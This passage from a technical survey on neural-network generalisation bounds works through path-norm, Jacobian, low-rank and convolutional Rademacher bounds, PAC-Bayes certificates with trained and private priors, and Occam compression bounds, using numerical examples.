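The covering bound can measure each layer's (2,1)-norm from the network's random starting weights instead of from zero, because training did not choose those weights. Suppose that in the running example training changes each encoder matrix by a matrix with ten nonzero singular values, each 0.1, spread evenly over the neurons, and leaves the spectral norms at 1. The correction then falls from 1,950 to about 200. Ignoring constants, the complexity term falls from 87 to 9, so the bound is still vacuous.

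For networks with one hidden layer, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, go further. They measure the change with a path norm, which adds up the strengths of the routes through the network. If neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, starting weights wⱼ⁰ and outgoing weight vⱼ, then

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

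κ is never larger than the head's norm times the Frobenius distance from initialisation, and it can be much smaller. If only one of 512 neurons moves and all have equal outgoing weights, κ is smaller than that product by a factor of √512 ≈ 23.

The usual peeling argument pulls the length of wⱼ out of the ReLU, but this doesn't work for the length of wⱼ − wⱼ⁰. Lei and Xie instead subtract the starting network's output from the trained network's. Each neuron's contribution is then the difference between its activation after training and at the start, which is at most ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ for inputs of norm 1. They treat neurons that barely moved separately, and sort the others into groups by distance, with the distance doubling from one group to the next. Dividing a neuron's contribution by the distance it moved leaves a function whose complexity doesn't depend on that distance. Taking the maximum over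 all groups and neurons adds only a logarithm of the width. For a ReLU network with a single output,

Rad(F) ≤ (B/n)·√( Σᵢ ‖φ₀(xᵢ)‖² ) + κ·( (2+√5)·‖X‖/n + c·√λ/n )

where B is the norm of the head, φ₀ is the encoder at its starting weights, λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, and c is an explicit factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the width. The first term is exactly the bound for a frozen encoder, here the random one that training started from. The second is the price of moving it.

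All the constants are explicit, so we can compute the bound for a two-layer version of the running example, with 512 hidden neurons, a head of norm 10 and starting weights of variance 2/512. The random features have a length of about 1, so the first term is 0.045, as before. The factor c is about 9 and λ is at most n, so the second term is at most 0.059κ. Doubling both terms and adding the confidence term gives about 11 + 12κ percentage points on top of the margin error. With no margin errors, the bound is below 50% if κ is below about 3.3.

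A κ of 3.3 allows very little movement. For inputs with 3,072 entries, each neuron starts with incoming weights of length about 3.5. If the 512 outgoing weights are normally distributed with a total norm of 10, this κ corresponds to moving every neuron by about 0.018, or half a percent of its starting length. The standard path norm, which measures from zero, would be about 625 before training, and Lei and Xie's version of that bound would add about 1,100 points.

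They also prove a lower bound of the same form as the Frobenius version of their result, which replaces κ by the head's norm times the Frobenius distance. The upper bound therefore has the right form, up to a logarithm. However, in this example the coefficient of the distance is about 75 times larger in the upper bound than in the lower one.

Lei and Xie computed the bound for networks of 64 to 262,144 hidden neurons that distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 7 (13,007 training images from MNIST), and for networks of up to 131,072 neurons that distinguish aeroplanes from cars (10,000 images from CIFAR-10). The bound stayed below 1 at every width, even though the widest network had over 260 million weights. They report this for none of the earlier bounds they compared. They call their bound non-vacuous, but with two classes of about equal size, a bound has to be below 0.5 to beat random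 guessing. Their bound also covers only the generalisation gap, so the training loss has to be added to it.

### Measured activations and Jacobians

For deeper networks, the product of spectral norms remains the main obstacle to a tight bound. It enters the covering bound through worst-case limits on the norm of each layer's inputs and on how much an error in that layer's output can grow before it reaches the score.

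Wei and Ma derived a bound in 2019 that replaces both with quantities measured on the training data. One is the largest length hⱼ₋₁ of the inputs to layer j. The other is the largest norm Jⱼ of the Jacobian from layer j's output to the score. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives at a given input, and its spectral norm is the most it can stretch a tiny change there. The main part of such a bound has the form

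(1 / γ√n) · ( Σⱼ ( hⱼ₋₁ · bⱼ · Jⱼ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

where bⱼ is the layer's (2,1)-norm, as before. The proof makes the measured values legitimate by loss function augmentation, so the bound also has to include the complexity of the limits that this adds to the loss. Bounding how Jacobians vary with the weights requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. Ledent and colleagues count bounds with this kind of data dependence among the most impressive recent ones.

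The gain can be very large when the product of a network's spectral norms far exceeds its typical stretch. In a freshly initialised network like the one in the earlier example, the spectral norms of the eight layers above the first multiply to about 4,100, while random-matrix theory predicts that the largest stretch of the corresponding Jacobian is about 5.

In the running example, measuring activations and Jacobians can shrink the complexity term by at most a factor of ten, from 87 to 8.7. In a ReLU network without offsets, the score equals the Jacobian at the input times the activations, for any layer. If layer j has spectral norm 1, an example with a margin of 1 therefore needs hⱼ₋₁ · Jⱼ to be at least 1, and the products of spectral norms gave 10. The remaining 8.7 is the correction for depth and width, which these measurements don't reduce. Wei and Ma state their theorem up to constants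 and logarithms, so the formula above gives a rate, not a numerical guarantee.

### Low-rank layers

The correction includes the number of directions in which each layer acts. Trained weight matrices often act strongly in only a few directions, partly because of weight decay. A network of L layers without activations computes a single matrix A. According to a theorem that Ledent and colleagues quote, the smallest total squared weight that produces A is L times the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With ten layers, this minimum is 10 if A has one nonzero singular value of 1, and 17.4 if it has two of 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours concentrating the same sum of singular values in fewer directions, and does so more strongly in deeper networks.

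Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, prove a bound for networks whose layers have limited spectral norm and rank. They apply Maurer's chain rule once per layer, which multiplies each new layer's complexity by the diameter of the set of outputs that the layers below can produce. For given inputs, a ReLU network acts as a product of matrices, and the rank of a product is at most the smallest rank among its factors. The diameter therefore depends on the smallest rank below the new layer, and the ranks don't multiply from layer to layer. For inputs of norm at most 1, rank at most r and width at most H, the result is

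Gaussian complexity ≲ C₁^L · (product of spectral norms) · L · r · √(H/n)

Without C₁^L, this is about 101 in the running example. The covering bound, simplified in the same way, is √(L/r) times as large, so the new bound is smaller only when the depth L exceeds the rank r. In the running example, L and r are both 10, so the two bounds are equal.

C₁ is the constant that Maurer left unspecified. Ledent and colleagues call it intractable and suggest that it is at least 11, which would make C₁^L at least 25.9 billion with ten layers. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conjecture that the factor comes from the proof technique, as the 2^L in the first peeling bounds did. As it stands, nobody can evaluate the bound, and Pinto and colleagues compute no value for a trained network.

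They also consider neural collapse, in which the top layers of trained classifiers tend to reduce each class to nearly a single point. With two classes, these layers then have rank 1, and the argument behind Golowich and colleagues' depth-independent bound allows them to be dropped from the bound, but this adds an unspecified constant and a factor of (ln n)^(3/2), about 36 at 50,000 examples. The argument requires a rank of exactly 1, so it doesn't cover trained matrices that are only close to rank 1.

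Ledent and colleagues handle approximate low rank and avoid the constant raised to the depth. They use Schatten quasi-norms, which add up the singular values after raising each to a power p. At p = 0 the sum counts the nonzero singular values, which is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. Their bound on the gap for fully connected networks is, up to constants and logarithms,

√( (L/n) · Σⱼ S^(2p/(p+2)) · Qⱼ^(2/(p+2)) · (Hⱼ + Hⱼ₋₁)^(1+p/(p+2)) )

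where S is the product of all the spectral norms and the largest input length, Hⱼ is the width of layer j, and Qⱼ is the sum of its singular values raised to the power p, after dividing each by the largest. At p = 0 the product S disappears and each layer contributes its rank times its two widths, roughly the number of values needed to write down a matrix of that rank. As p grows, the norms matter more and the rank less. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, and each layer can have its own.

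The next table gives the contribution of one 512 × 512 layer when S = 10. In the first case, the layer has the running example's ten singular values of 1. In the second, its singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/512, so it has full rank but most of its singular values are small.

| p | Ten equal singular values | Singular values 1, 1/2, …, 1/512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,240 | 524,000 |
| 1 | 222,000 | 172,000 |
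| 2 | 1,040,000 | 420,000 |

Counting parameters is best when the rank is exactly low, and an intermediate p is best when the singular values decay gradually. With p = 0 and every hidden constant and logarithm set to 1, the bound for the whole running example is 4.3, or 430 points, which is still vacuous. About 3.7 million examples would bring it down to 50 points, compared with trillions for the Frobenius bounds. The hidden factors make the actual figure higher. Ledent and colleagues note that their bound has more logarithmic factors than Pinto and colleagues' does.

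Low rank is not necessary for good generalisation, since networks with high-rank weights can generalise well too. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Why High-Rank Neural Networks Generalize?*, derive a Rademacher bound with the determinants of the weight matrices in the denominator:

Rad(F) ≤ (other factors) / ( √n · Πⱼ det(WⱼᵀWⱼ)^(1/4) )

Large singular values in every direction make the denominator large. The paper points out that the other factors can grow too, because larger weights spread the activations over a larger region. The theorem applies to a slightly smoothed version of the network, and it includes a factor that grows as the smoothing shrinks. For a 784-pixel image and Gaussian smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.22 per pixel, that factor exceeds 10^300 under the paper's formula. The bound also does not cover ReLU, because its derivative is zero for negative inputs.

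Hashimoto and colleagues tested the bound as a training penalty but didn't compute a certificate. With 1,000 MNIST training images, this penalty gave higher test accuracy than one based on an earlier determinant bound. It also improved LeNet, a small convolutional network, over training without a penalty.

### Convolutional filters

Convolutional networks offer another way to reduce the norms. Each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same filter, a small grid of weights, at every position in the image. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, a filter of Frobenius norm 1 applied at 1,024 positions has Frobenius norm 32. Over nine such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 3.5×10¹³ for the weight matrices but only 1 for the filters.

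Galanti and colleagues (2023) found a peeling bound that uses the norms of the filters. In the form that Ledent and colleagues give, the complexity is of order

√L · (product of the filters' Frobenius norms) · (product of the patch sizes) · (largest norm of an input patch) / √n

An input patch has a much smaller norm than the whole image. If an image has norm 1 and 1,024 pixels of equal magnitude, a 3 × 3 patch has norm 0.09. But the patch sizes still multiply across layers. A 3 × 3 filter contributes a factor of at least 3, so nine layers contribute at least 3⁹, or about 20,000. Ledent and colleagues observe that the bound remains exponential in depth unless the filters cover a single position, and that it suits very small filters best. Pinto and colleagues describe the values for convolutional networks as approaching non-vacuity, so they are still vacuous.

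Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, claims to have reached it. The paper measures the complexity by the largest entry of the output vector, and each layer by the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron. Activations such as the sigmoid, which are odd functions apart from a constant shift, then add no factor of 2 per layer. For an input with D entries, the complexity is at most

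√( (D+1)/n ) · (product over layers of Lipschitz constant × largest absolute weight sum)

apart from small additions for the constant shift. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, so each layer's factor is a quarter of its largest weight sum. Truong evaluates this on a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 with 12,665 MNIST images. The complexity comes out at 0.00504. With γ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate is 12.1%, far below the 50% of random guessing, and the measured test error is 0.095%.

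If this were correct, it would be the best norm-based result, but its numbers are inconsistent. Dividing 0.00504 by √(785/12,665) leaves about 0.02 for the product of the layers' factors. That product also limits how much the network can stretch distances between inputs, measured by the largest entry. The theorem assumes inputs with entries between −1 and 1, so two images differ by at most 2 in any entry, and each output by at most 0.04. The difference between the two class scores can therefore vary by at most 0.08 over all images. But the bound is 12.1% only if about 99.3% of the training images have a margin of at least 0.5. The score difference must then be at least 0.5 for most images of one digit and at most −0.5 for most images of the other, a range of at least 1.

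A likely explanation is that the formula for the second convolutional layer sums the nine weights of a single 3 × 3 grid. In a standard network, each neuron in that layer has one such grid for each of the first layer's 32 channels, and the sum has to include them all. Including them could multiply the complexity by up to 32, and a factor of six is enough to push the bound past 50%. A less serious problem is that the bound uses the trained network's weight sums as if they had been fixed in advance. The practitioner could correct this by splitting δ over the possible values, which would loosen the bound only slightly.

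The held-out formula gives a tighter bound for the same network without using any norms. The network misclassifies two of the 2,115 MNIST test images of the digits 0 and 1, a test error of 0.095%. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds its true error by 2.8% at 95% confidence.

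## Computing a PAC-Bayes certificate

A norm-based bound covers every network within its norm limits, including networks that training would never reach. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far training moves from a starting point that the practitioner fixes before seeing the data. The tradeoff is that the bound applies to a random predictor, which draws a new network from a probability distribution for each prediction.

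The bound compares two such distributions, a prior P, which must not depend on the sample used to evaluate the bound, and a posterior Q, which may depend on it in any way. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, stress that Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule, despite the names. R(Q) is the average risk of networks drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) is their average empirical risk.

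### The theorem and its proof

Langford and Seeger proved the main theorem in 2001, and Maurer sharpened it in 2004. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state it in its current form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ c, where c = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

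On the left, kl(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) measures the distance between two error rates. It is zero when q = p and grows as q rises above p, so the certificate is the largest q for which kl(R̂(Q)‖q) is at most c. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the average, over networks drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the network's likelihood under Q to its likelihood under P. Its unit is the nat.

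Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(q−p)², the theorem also has a simpler and looser square-root form:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(c/2)

The proof starts with Maurer's result that, for any network h chosen before seeing the sample, the average of exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))) over samples is at most 2√n. The prior P doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples, the average of this exponential over P is at most 2√n/δ.

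The next step, called change of measure, carries this over to the posterior. For any function g of the network,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)]

This follows from writing the average of exp(g) under P as the average of exp(g)·P/Q under Q, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With g(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), the average of g under Q is then at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is convex, the kl of the two average error rates is at most the average of the kl values, so dividing by n gives the theorem.

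The proof relies on a single high-probability event, which depends on the prior P but not on the posterior Q. When that event occurs, the inequality holds for every Q at once, so the practitioner can search for the posterior with the lowest bound.

### What the KL term measures

The number of weights doesn't appear in the theorem. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL term is zero for a network of any size, and the square-root form adds 0.95 percentage points to the training error at 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, the KL term is ln(1/p). The KL term therefore measures how unusual the chosen networks are among those the practitioner might have drawn without data.

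The union bound is nearly a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. If the prior gives the same probability to each of K predictors and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln K. For all the 64-bit settings of ResNet-18's parameters, ln K is over 500 million nats. Priors that favour networks with short descriptions lead to the compression bounds in the next section.

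For neural networks, the usual prior and posterior are Gaussian, with independent noise on each weight. A weight with prior mean w₀ and variance λ, and posterior mean w and variance s, contributes

½ · [ (w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) ]

A weight that keeps its prior mean and variance adds nothing to the KL divergence, so weights that the network doesn't need don't have to increase it. Reducing the noise on one weight to a tenth of its prior standard deviation adds 1.8 nats even if the mean doesn't move, so a KL divergence of 5,000 nats allows about 2,800 such weights. A network with millions of weights must therefore tolerate, on nearly all of them, about as much noise as the prior has.

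### An example with 5,000 nats

Suppose a practitioner with the running example's 50,000 training examples has found a posterior with a KL of 5,000 nats, and that networks drawn from it misclassify 2% of those examples on average. The logarithm in the theorem is 9.1, so c = 5,009/50,000 = 0.100. The square-root form gives a bound of 2% + √0.0501 = 24.4%.

For the kl form, we find the certificate by trying values of q. kl(0.02‖q) is 0.051 at q = 10% and 0.153 at q = 20%, and it reaches 0.100 at q = 15.1%, so the certificate is 15.1%. The square-root form is much looser because it allows for the same random fluctuation at every error rate, whereas the empirical error of a network with a true error of 2% fluctuates much less than that of one that guesses.

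The exact value has no closed formula, but García-Pérez and colleagues proved a new approximation, R̂(Q) + c + √(2·R̂(Q)·c), which gives 18.3% here. The kl form of the bound would not reach 50% until the KL rose to about 29,700 nats.

### Fitting the posterior

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) turned the theorem into a practical procedure for networks with many more weights than training examples. In 2001, Langford and Caruana had certified networks with two hidden neurons by testing how much noise each weight could tolerate. Testing weights one at a time is uninformative in a large network because hardly any single weight matters on its own.

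Dziugaite and Roy centre the prior on the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data. If the prior were centred on zero, these weights would also count towards the bound's complexity term. In a network with 471,000 weights, they would add about 118,000 nats at the prior variance from which the optimisation begins. To choose the variance λ using the data, Dziugaite and Roy apply the theorem to a grid of variances and split δ among them, which adds only about 12 nats.

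The posterior's means start at the trained weights. Gradient descent on the square-root bound then adjusts the mean and variance of every weight, using one randomly drawn network at each step. The 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, so the optimisation uses the logistic loss instead, which is a smooth upper bound on it.

The average training error of the random network has no exact formula either. Dziugaite and Roy draw 150,000 networks from the posterior, average their training errors, and use another kl inequality to allow for the sampling error. This raises an average of 2% to an upper bound of about 2.1%. They put this bound into the theorem and solve for q numerically. The overall confidence is 96.5%, because the sampling step can also fail.

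They tested the procedure on 55,000 MNIST images, with the labels reduced to two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9):

| Network | Weights | KL (nats) | Certificate | Test error of the random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

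These were the first non-vacuous certificates for trained networks with more weights than examples. The larger network has five times as many weights, but its KL is only 1.7 times as large. The random-label result shows that the bound depends on the solution training found, not only on the architecture. The certificates are still about five times the test error, and a held-out bound for the original networks was around 3%.

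The square-root form overstates the effect of the KL when errors are small, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained by minimising a bound that is tighter below 25% error. With a random prior, they certified a small convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits at 21.7% error, with a test error of 5.1%. Giving the KL only a small fraction of its weight during training lowered the test error to 3.1% but raised the certificate to 28.2%, because the certificate includes the full KL.

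CIFAR-10 is much harder. With random priors, García-Pérez and colleagues certified error bounds of 73.8% on a network of 9,946 weights and 75.8% on one of about 316,000, while random guessing among the ten classes gives 90% error. On larger networks, the bound was vacuous and the KL was zero. Moving away from the prior would have increased the KL penalty more than it reduced the training loss, so the optimisation left the network untrained.

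### Priors trained on part of the data

A better prior is already close to a good network, which keeps the KL term small. The practitioner can train such a prior on part of the sample, because the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound. The posterior can then train on the whole sample, but n in the theorem counts only the examples not used to train the prior.

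If the practitioner in the running example uses 35,000 examples for the prior, 15,000 remain for the bound, and each nat of KL adds 3.3 times as much to its complexity term. With a KL of 5,000 nats, the certificate would rise from 15% to 34%. The split tightens the certificate only if the KL falls below about 1,500 nats.

In practice, it falls much further. On MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used ordinary training on half of the data to set the prior mean, which reduced the convolutional network's KL from about 6,200 nats to less than 10. The CIFAR-10 network in the next table has 15 layers and about 13 million weights.

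| Data set | Prior | Published certificate | Recalculated certificate | Test error of the random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 21.7% | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | trained on 50% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained on 50% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained on 70% | 16.7% | 17.6% | 14.8% |

The recalculated column is needed because the published certificates for trained priors appear slightly too low. The published training errors and KL values reproduce them only if n is the size of the full training set (60,000 or 50,000 examples). The recalculation sets n to the number of examples the prior didn't see. The corrections are small here, and the results remain far better than those for random priors.

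Most of this tightness comes from holding out data. On CIFAR-10, the prior trained on 70% of the data is centred on an ordinary network with a test error of 14.9%. If that network had the same error rate on the 15,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality would give it a certificate of 15.9%, without any noise or posterior. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method becomes equivalent to a train-test split with added complexity.

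Learning from the remaining data can improve the posterior, but it loosens the certificate. For a nine-layer network with a prior trained on half of CIFAR-10, one training objective reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. Its published certificate was 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for an objective that kept the posterior closer to the prior.

### Priors trained privately on all the data

Differential privacy allows the whole sample to be used both to train the prior and to compute the bound. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, the trained network contains little information about any single example, which also limits how much it can contain about the whole sample.

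Max-information I measures this dependence in nats. Apart from a small probability β, no combination of sample and trained network is more than e^I times as likely as it would be if the network had come from a separate sample. To allow for the dependence, we can therefore apply the theorem with a failure probability that is e^I times smaller. The failure probability enters through a logarithm, so this simply adds I to the KL:

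kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + I + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n

Dziugaite and Roy proved the first bound of this kind in 2018, but it requires pure ε-privacy, which most practical training algorithms lack. Their experiments used an approximation that the guarantee doesn't formally cover.

*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) extends the max-information bounds to the weaker kinds of privacy that practical algorithms provide. It also reduces the main term of the bound for pure privacy from nε²/2 to nε²/8. With 50,000 examples, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.025, the older formula adds about 4,100 nats to the KL and the new one about 1,100.

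They train the prior with DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that shortens any example's gradient above a set length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. The max-information then follows from the training settings, and the penalty for it ranges from 342 to 1,224 nats in the next table.

| Network | Random prior | Privately trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million weights | 32.5% | 23.3% |
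| CIFAR-10, 9,946 weights | 73.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million weights | vacuous | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million weights | vacuous | 75.7% |

The certificates for the large networks are non-vacuous without held-out data, compression or a special way of writing the weights. But they are more than 50 percentage points worse than the certificate from a 70% split, largely because private training produces inaccurate networks. The privately trained network with 13.2 million weights misclassified 78% of its training images, and fitting a posterior reduced this to 65%.

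At a fixed privacy level, the dominant part of the max-information grows in proportion to n, so dividing by n doesn't make it vanish. Lampert and colleagues therefore recommend tightening the bound through stronger privacy rather than more data, although more data allows more noise without losing accuracy. They argue for private priors because a data split doesn't explain why the prior itself didn't overfit, whereas their bound covers the whole training process.

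### A PAC-Bayes bound with spectral norms

PAC-Bayes doesn't guarantee a tight result. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses it to derive a bound from the spectral and Frobenius norms, and that bound is vacuous for the same reasons as other norm-based bounds.

They begin with a lemma that removes the randomness. Suppose we add random noise to the trained weights, and with probability at least one half it changes no class score by as much as γ/4 on any possible input. Then the original network satisfies

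error rate ≤ margin error + 4·√( ( KL + ln(6n/δ) ) / (n−1) )

where KL is the divergence between the noisy network and the prior. The next step is to find out how much noise the scores can take. If the noise in each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1/d of that layer's, where d is the number of layers, the scores change by at most

e · (product of spectral norms) · Σⱼ ‖Uⱼ‖/‖Wⱼ‖

for inputs of norm 1, where Wⱼ is the weight matrix of layer j and Uⱼ is its noise. This determines the largest safe noise level σ, and with a prior centred on zero the KL is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². The resulting bound is, up to constants,

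√( d²·H·ln(dH) · (product of spectral norms)² · Σⱼ (Frobenius norm / spectral norm)² / (γ²n) )

where H is the width.

With the constants from the proof, the safe noise level in the running example is about 4×10⁻⁶ per weight, roughly 1/1,800 of a typical weight. At that noise level, the KL is about 4×10¹² nats, and the bound adds about 36,000 to the margin error. By comparison, García-Pérez and colleagues use prior standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08 in their experiments.

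The spectral-norm paper uses the same theorem as Dziugaite and Roy's certificates, but it derives the noise level from a worst-case calculation over all inputs, and the KL grows with the inverse square of the noise level. Dziugaite and Roy instead searched for the noise that the trained network tolerates on its training examples. The spectral-norm paper acknowledges that Dziugaite and Roy's numbers are much tighter.

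### Removing the noise

A PAC-Bayes certificate doesn't directly cover the network at the centre of the posterior, which is usually the one people want to deploy. In experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the central network was often more accurate than networks sampled from the posterior. With a random prior, the MNIST convolutional network had a test error of 2.6% without weight noise and 5.1% with it. But the theorem doesn't rule out a central network that is much worse than its neighbours.

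A majority vote over the posterior has at most twice the average error of the individual networks, because whenever the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the networks are wrong there. The 15.1% in the earlier example becomes a guarantee of 30.2%, and the practitioner has to run many networks for each prediction.

For a linear head on a frozen encoder, the same argument covers the head without noise. Suppose the prior on the running example's head is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation 0.3 per weight, and the posterior is the same Gaussian centred on the trained head. The KL is 10²/(2 × 0.3²) = 556 nats. The noise changes a score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation at most 0.3, so it flips the prediction on an example with a margin of at least 1 with probability at most 0.04%. If all 50,000 training examples have such margins, the random head has a certificate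 of 1.3%.

The noise is symmetric, so whenever the trained head is wrong, the random head is wrong at least half the time. The trained head's error is therefore at most twice the random head's, or 2.6%, compared with 10.7% from the Rademacher bound. This advantage disappears if 5% of the examples have margins below 1. If we count those examples as errors, the random head's certificate is 9.0% and the trained head's is 18.0%, compared with just under 16% from the Rademacher bound.

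This symmetry doesn't extend to a deep network, where noise in one layer passes through the activations above it. One alternative is to certify a single network drawn from the posterior, which García-Pérez and colleagues list as an existing line of work. The proof is almost the same, but it replaces the KL, which is an average over the posterior, with the log-ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn network. For Gaussian distributions with equal variances and a KL of 5,000, this log-ratio typically varies by about 100 nats between draws, so the certificate stays near 15% if the drawn network also has a training error of 2%.

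The practitioner can then deploy one fixed network, but its weights still contain the noise. Without noise, the posterior would be a single point, and its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior would be infinite. The guarantee covers only one draw, so choosing the best of several draws requires splitting δ among them.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the original network unchanged. They certify a stand-in for it, which can be a PAC-Bayes predictor, and add a bound, computed from unlabelled data, on how often the stand-in and the network disagree.

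### Where weight noise does its damage

A PAC-Bayes certificate is tight only if the network still works with noisy weights. Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to see which part of the network fails first. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the accuracy of the network's own predictions fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour rule on the features of its last hidden layer still reached 84%. The nearest-neighbour rule also did better, by 2 to 46 points, with other activations and with partly corrupted labels.

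They take this to mean that the linear head is more fragile than the representation, so the head's fragility loosens a bound based on weight noise even when the features remain good. One likely explanation is that noise in the encoder can move all the features together, which leaves similar images close to each other but shifts them relative to a head fitted to the original features.

If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.02, halving the noise to 0.01 adds 0.32 nats per weight to the KL divergence. For ResNet-18 that is 3.7 million nats, which makes the bound vacuous with 50,000 examples. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 avoids this increase, but it quadruples the KL penalty for any given change in the weights.

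The measurement was made on an ordinarily trained network, whereas posterior optimisation looks for weights that tolerate noise. The measurement helps explain why adding noise to a finished network gives a poor certificate, but it doesn't show how much of the damage would remain after optimisation. Göring and colleagues offer the measurement as an intuition and note that tighter PAC-Bayes certificates exist.

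## Bounding the error by how far the network can be compressed

PAC-Bayes certificates usually cover a network with noisy weights. A compression-based certificate can cover a single network without noise, and it depends on the number of bits needed to encode that network.

### The Occam bound

The union bound gave each of K predictors an equal share, δ/K, of the allowed failure probability. The shares can also be unequal. Before seeing the data, give each predictor h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail for h with probability at most δ·P(h). The total chance of a failure is still at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor satisfies

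R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A code supplies suitable weights. Suppose it turns each predictor into a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. A run of fair coin flips starts with the string for h with probability 2^(−b), where b is the length of the string, and it can start with at most one of the strings. These probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and we can use them as weights. This gives the Occam bound:

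R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The name refers to Occam's razor, because the bound favours predictors with short descriptions. An ordinary file doesn't mark its own end, but making it do so adds only about 2·ln b to the numerator, or 19 for a 2,000-byte file. In the running example, the bound adds the following to the training error:

| Description | Bits | Points added |
|---|---|---|
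| 11.7 million weights of 32 bits (ResNet-18) | 374 million | 5,100 |
| One bit for each training label | 50,000 | 59 |
| 2,000 bytes | 16,000 | 33 |
| 180 bytes | 1,440 | 10 |

A network that has memorised 50,000 random binary labels needs about 50,000 bits to describe, because no code can describe most such sets of labels in fewer bits. The bound then adds 59 percentage points to the training error, so it can't certify that a memorising network generalises. For the bound to beat random guessing at zero training error, the network's description must be under about 4,500 bytes, or 0.72 bits per training example.

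The PAC-Bayes theorem also covers this case when the posterior puts all its probability on one network, and its kl form gives a tighter bound. For a 2,000-byte description and a training error of 5%, the kl form bounds the test error at 31.8% instead of 38.3%.

The description only has to be enough to rebuild the network with the decoder. The decoder can contain anything fixed before seeing the sample, such as the architecture, the random starting weights or a network trained on other data, and none of this counts towards the description's length in bits.

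### Training a network with a short description

Compressing a finished network rarely gets it down to a few thousand bytes, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, build compression into the training. They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + A·w

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only w, so the network can move only within a small random subspace of all possible weight settings. For ResNet-18 and 4,000 numbers in w, A would have 47 billion entries, so they build it from much smaller random matrices.

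They then round the entries of w to a few shared values and continue training, so that both adapt to the rounding. They store the result with arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes than rare ones.

Suppose the practitioner in the running example trains 4,000 numbers, rounds each to one of seven shared values, and encodes them at an average of 2 bits each. The encoded numbers take 8,002 bits, the seven shared values take 112 at 16 bits each, and their frequencies take 84. If the practitioner tried 64 combinations of settings, identifying the chosen one takes 6 more bits. The total is 8,204 bits, or about 1,000 bytes, which adds 24 points to the error bound.

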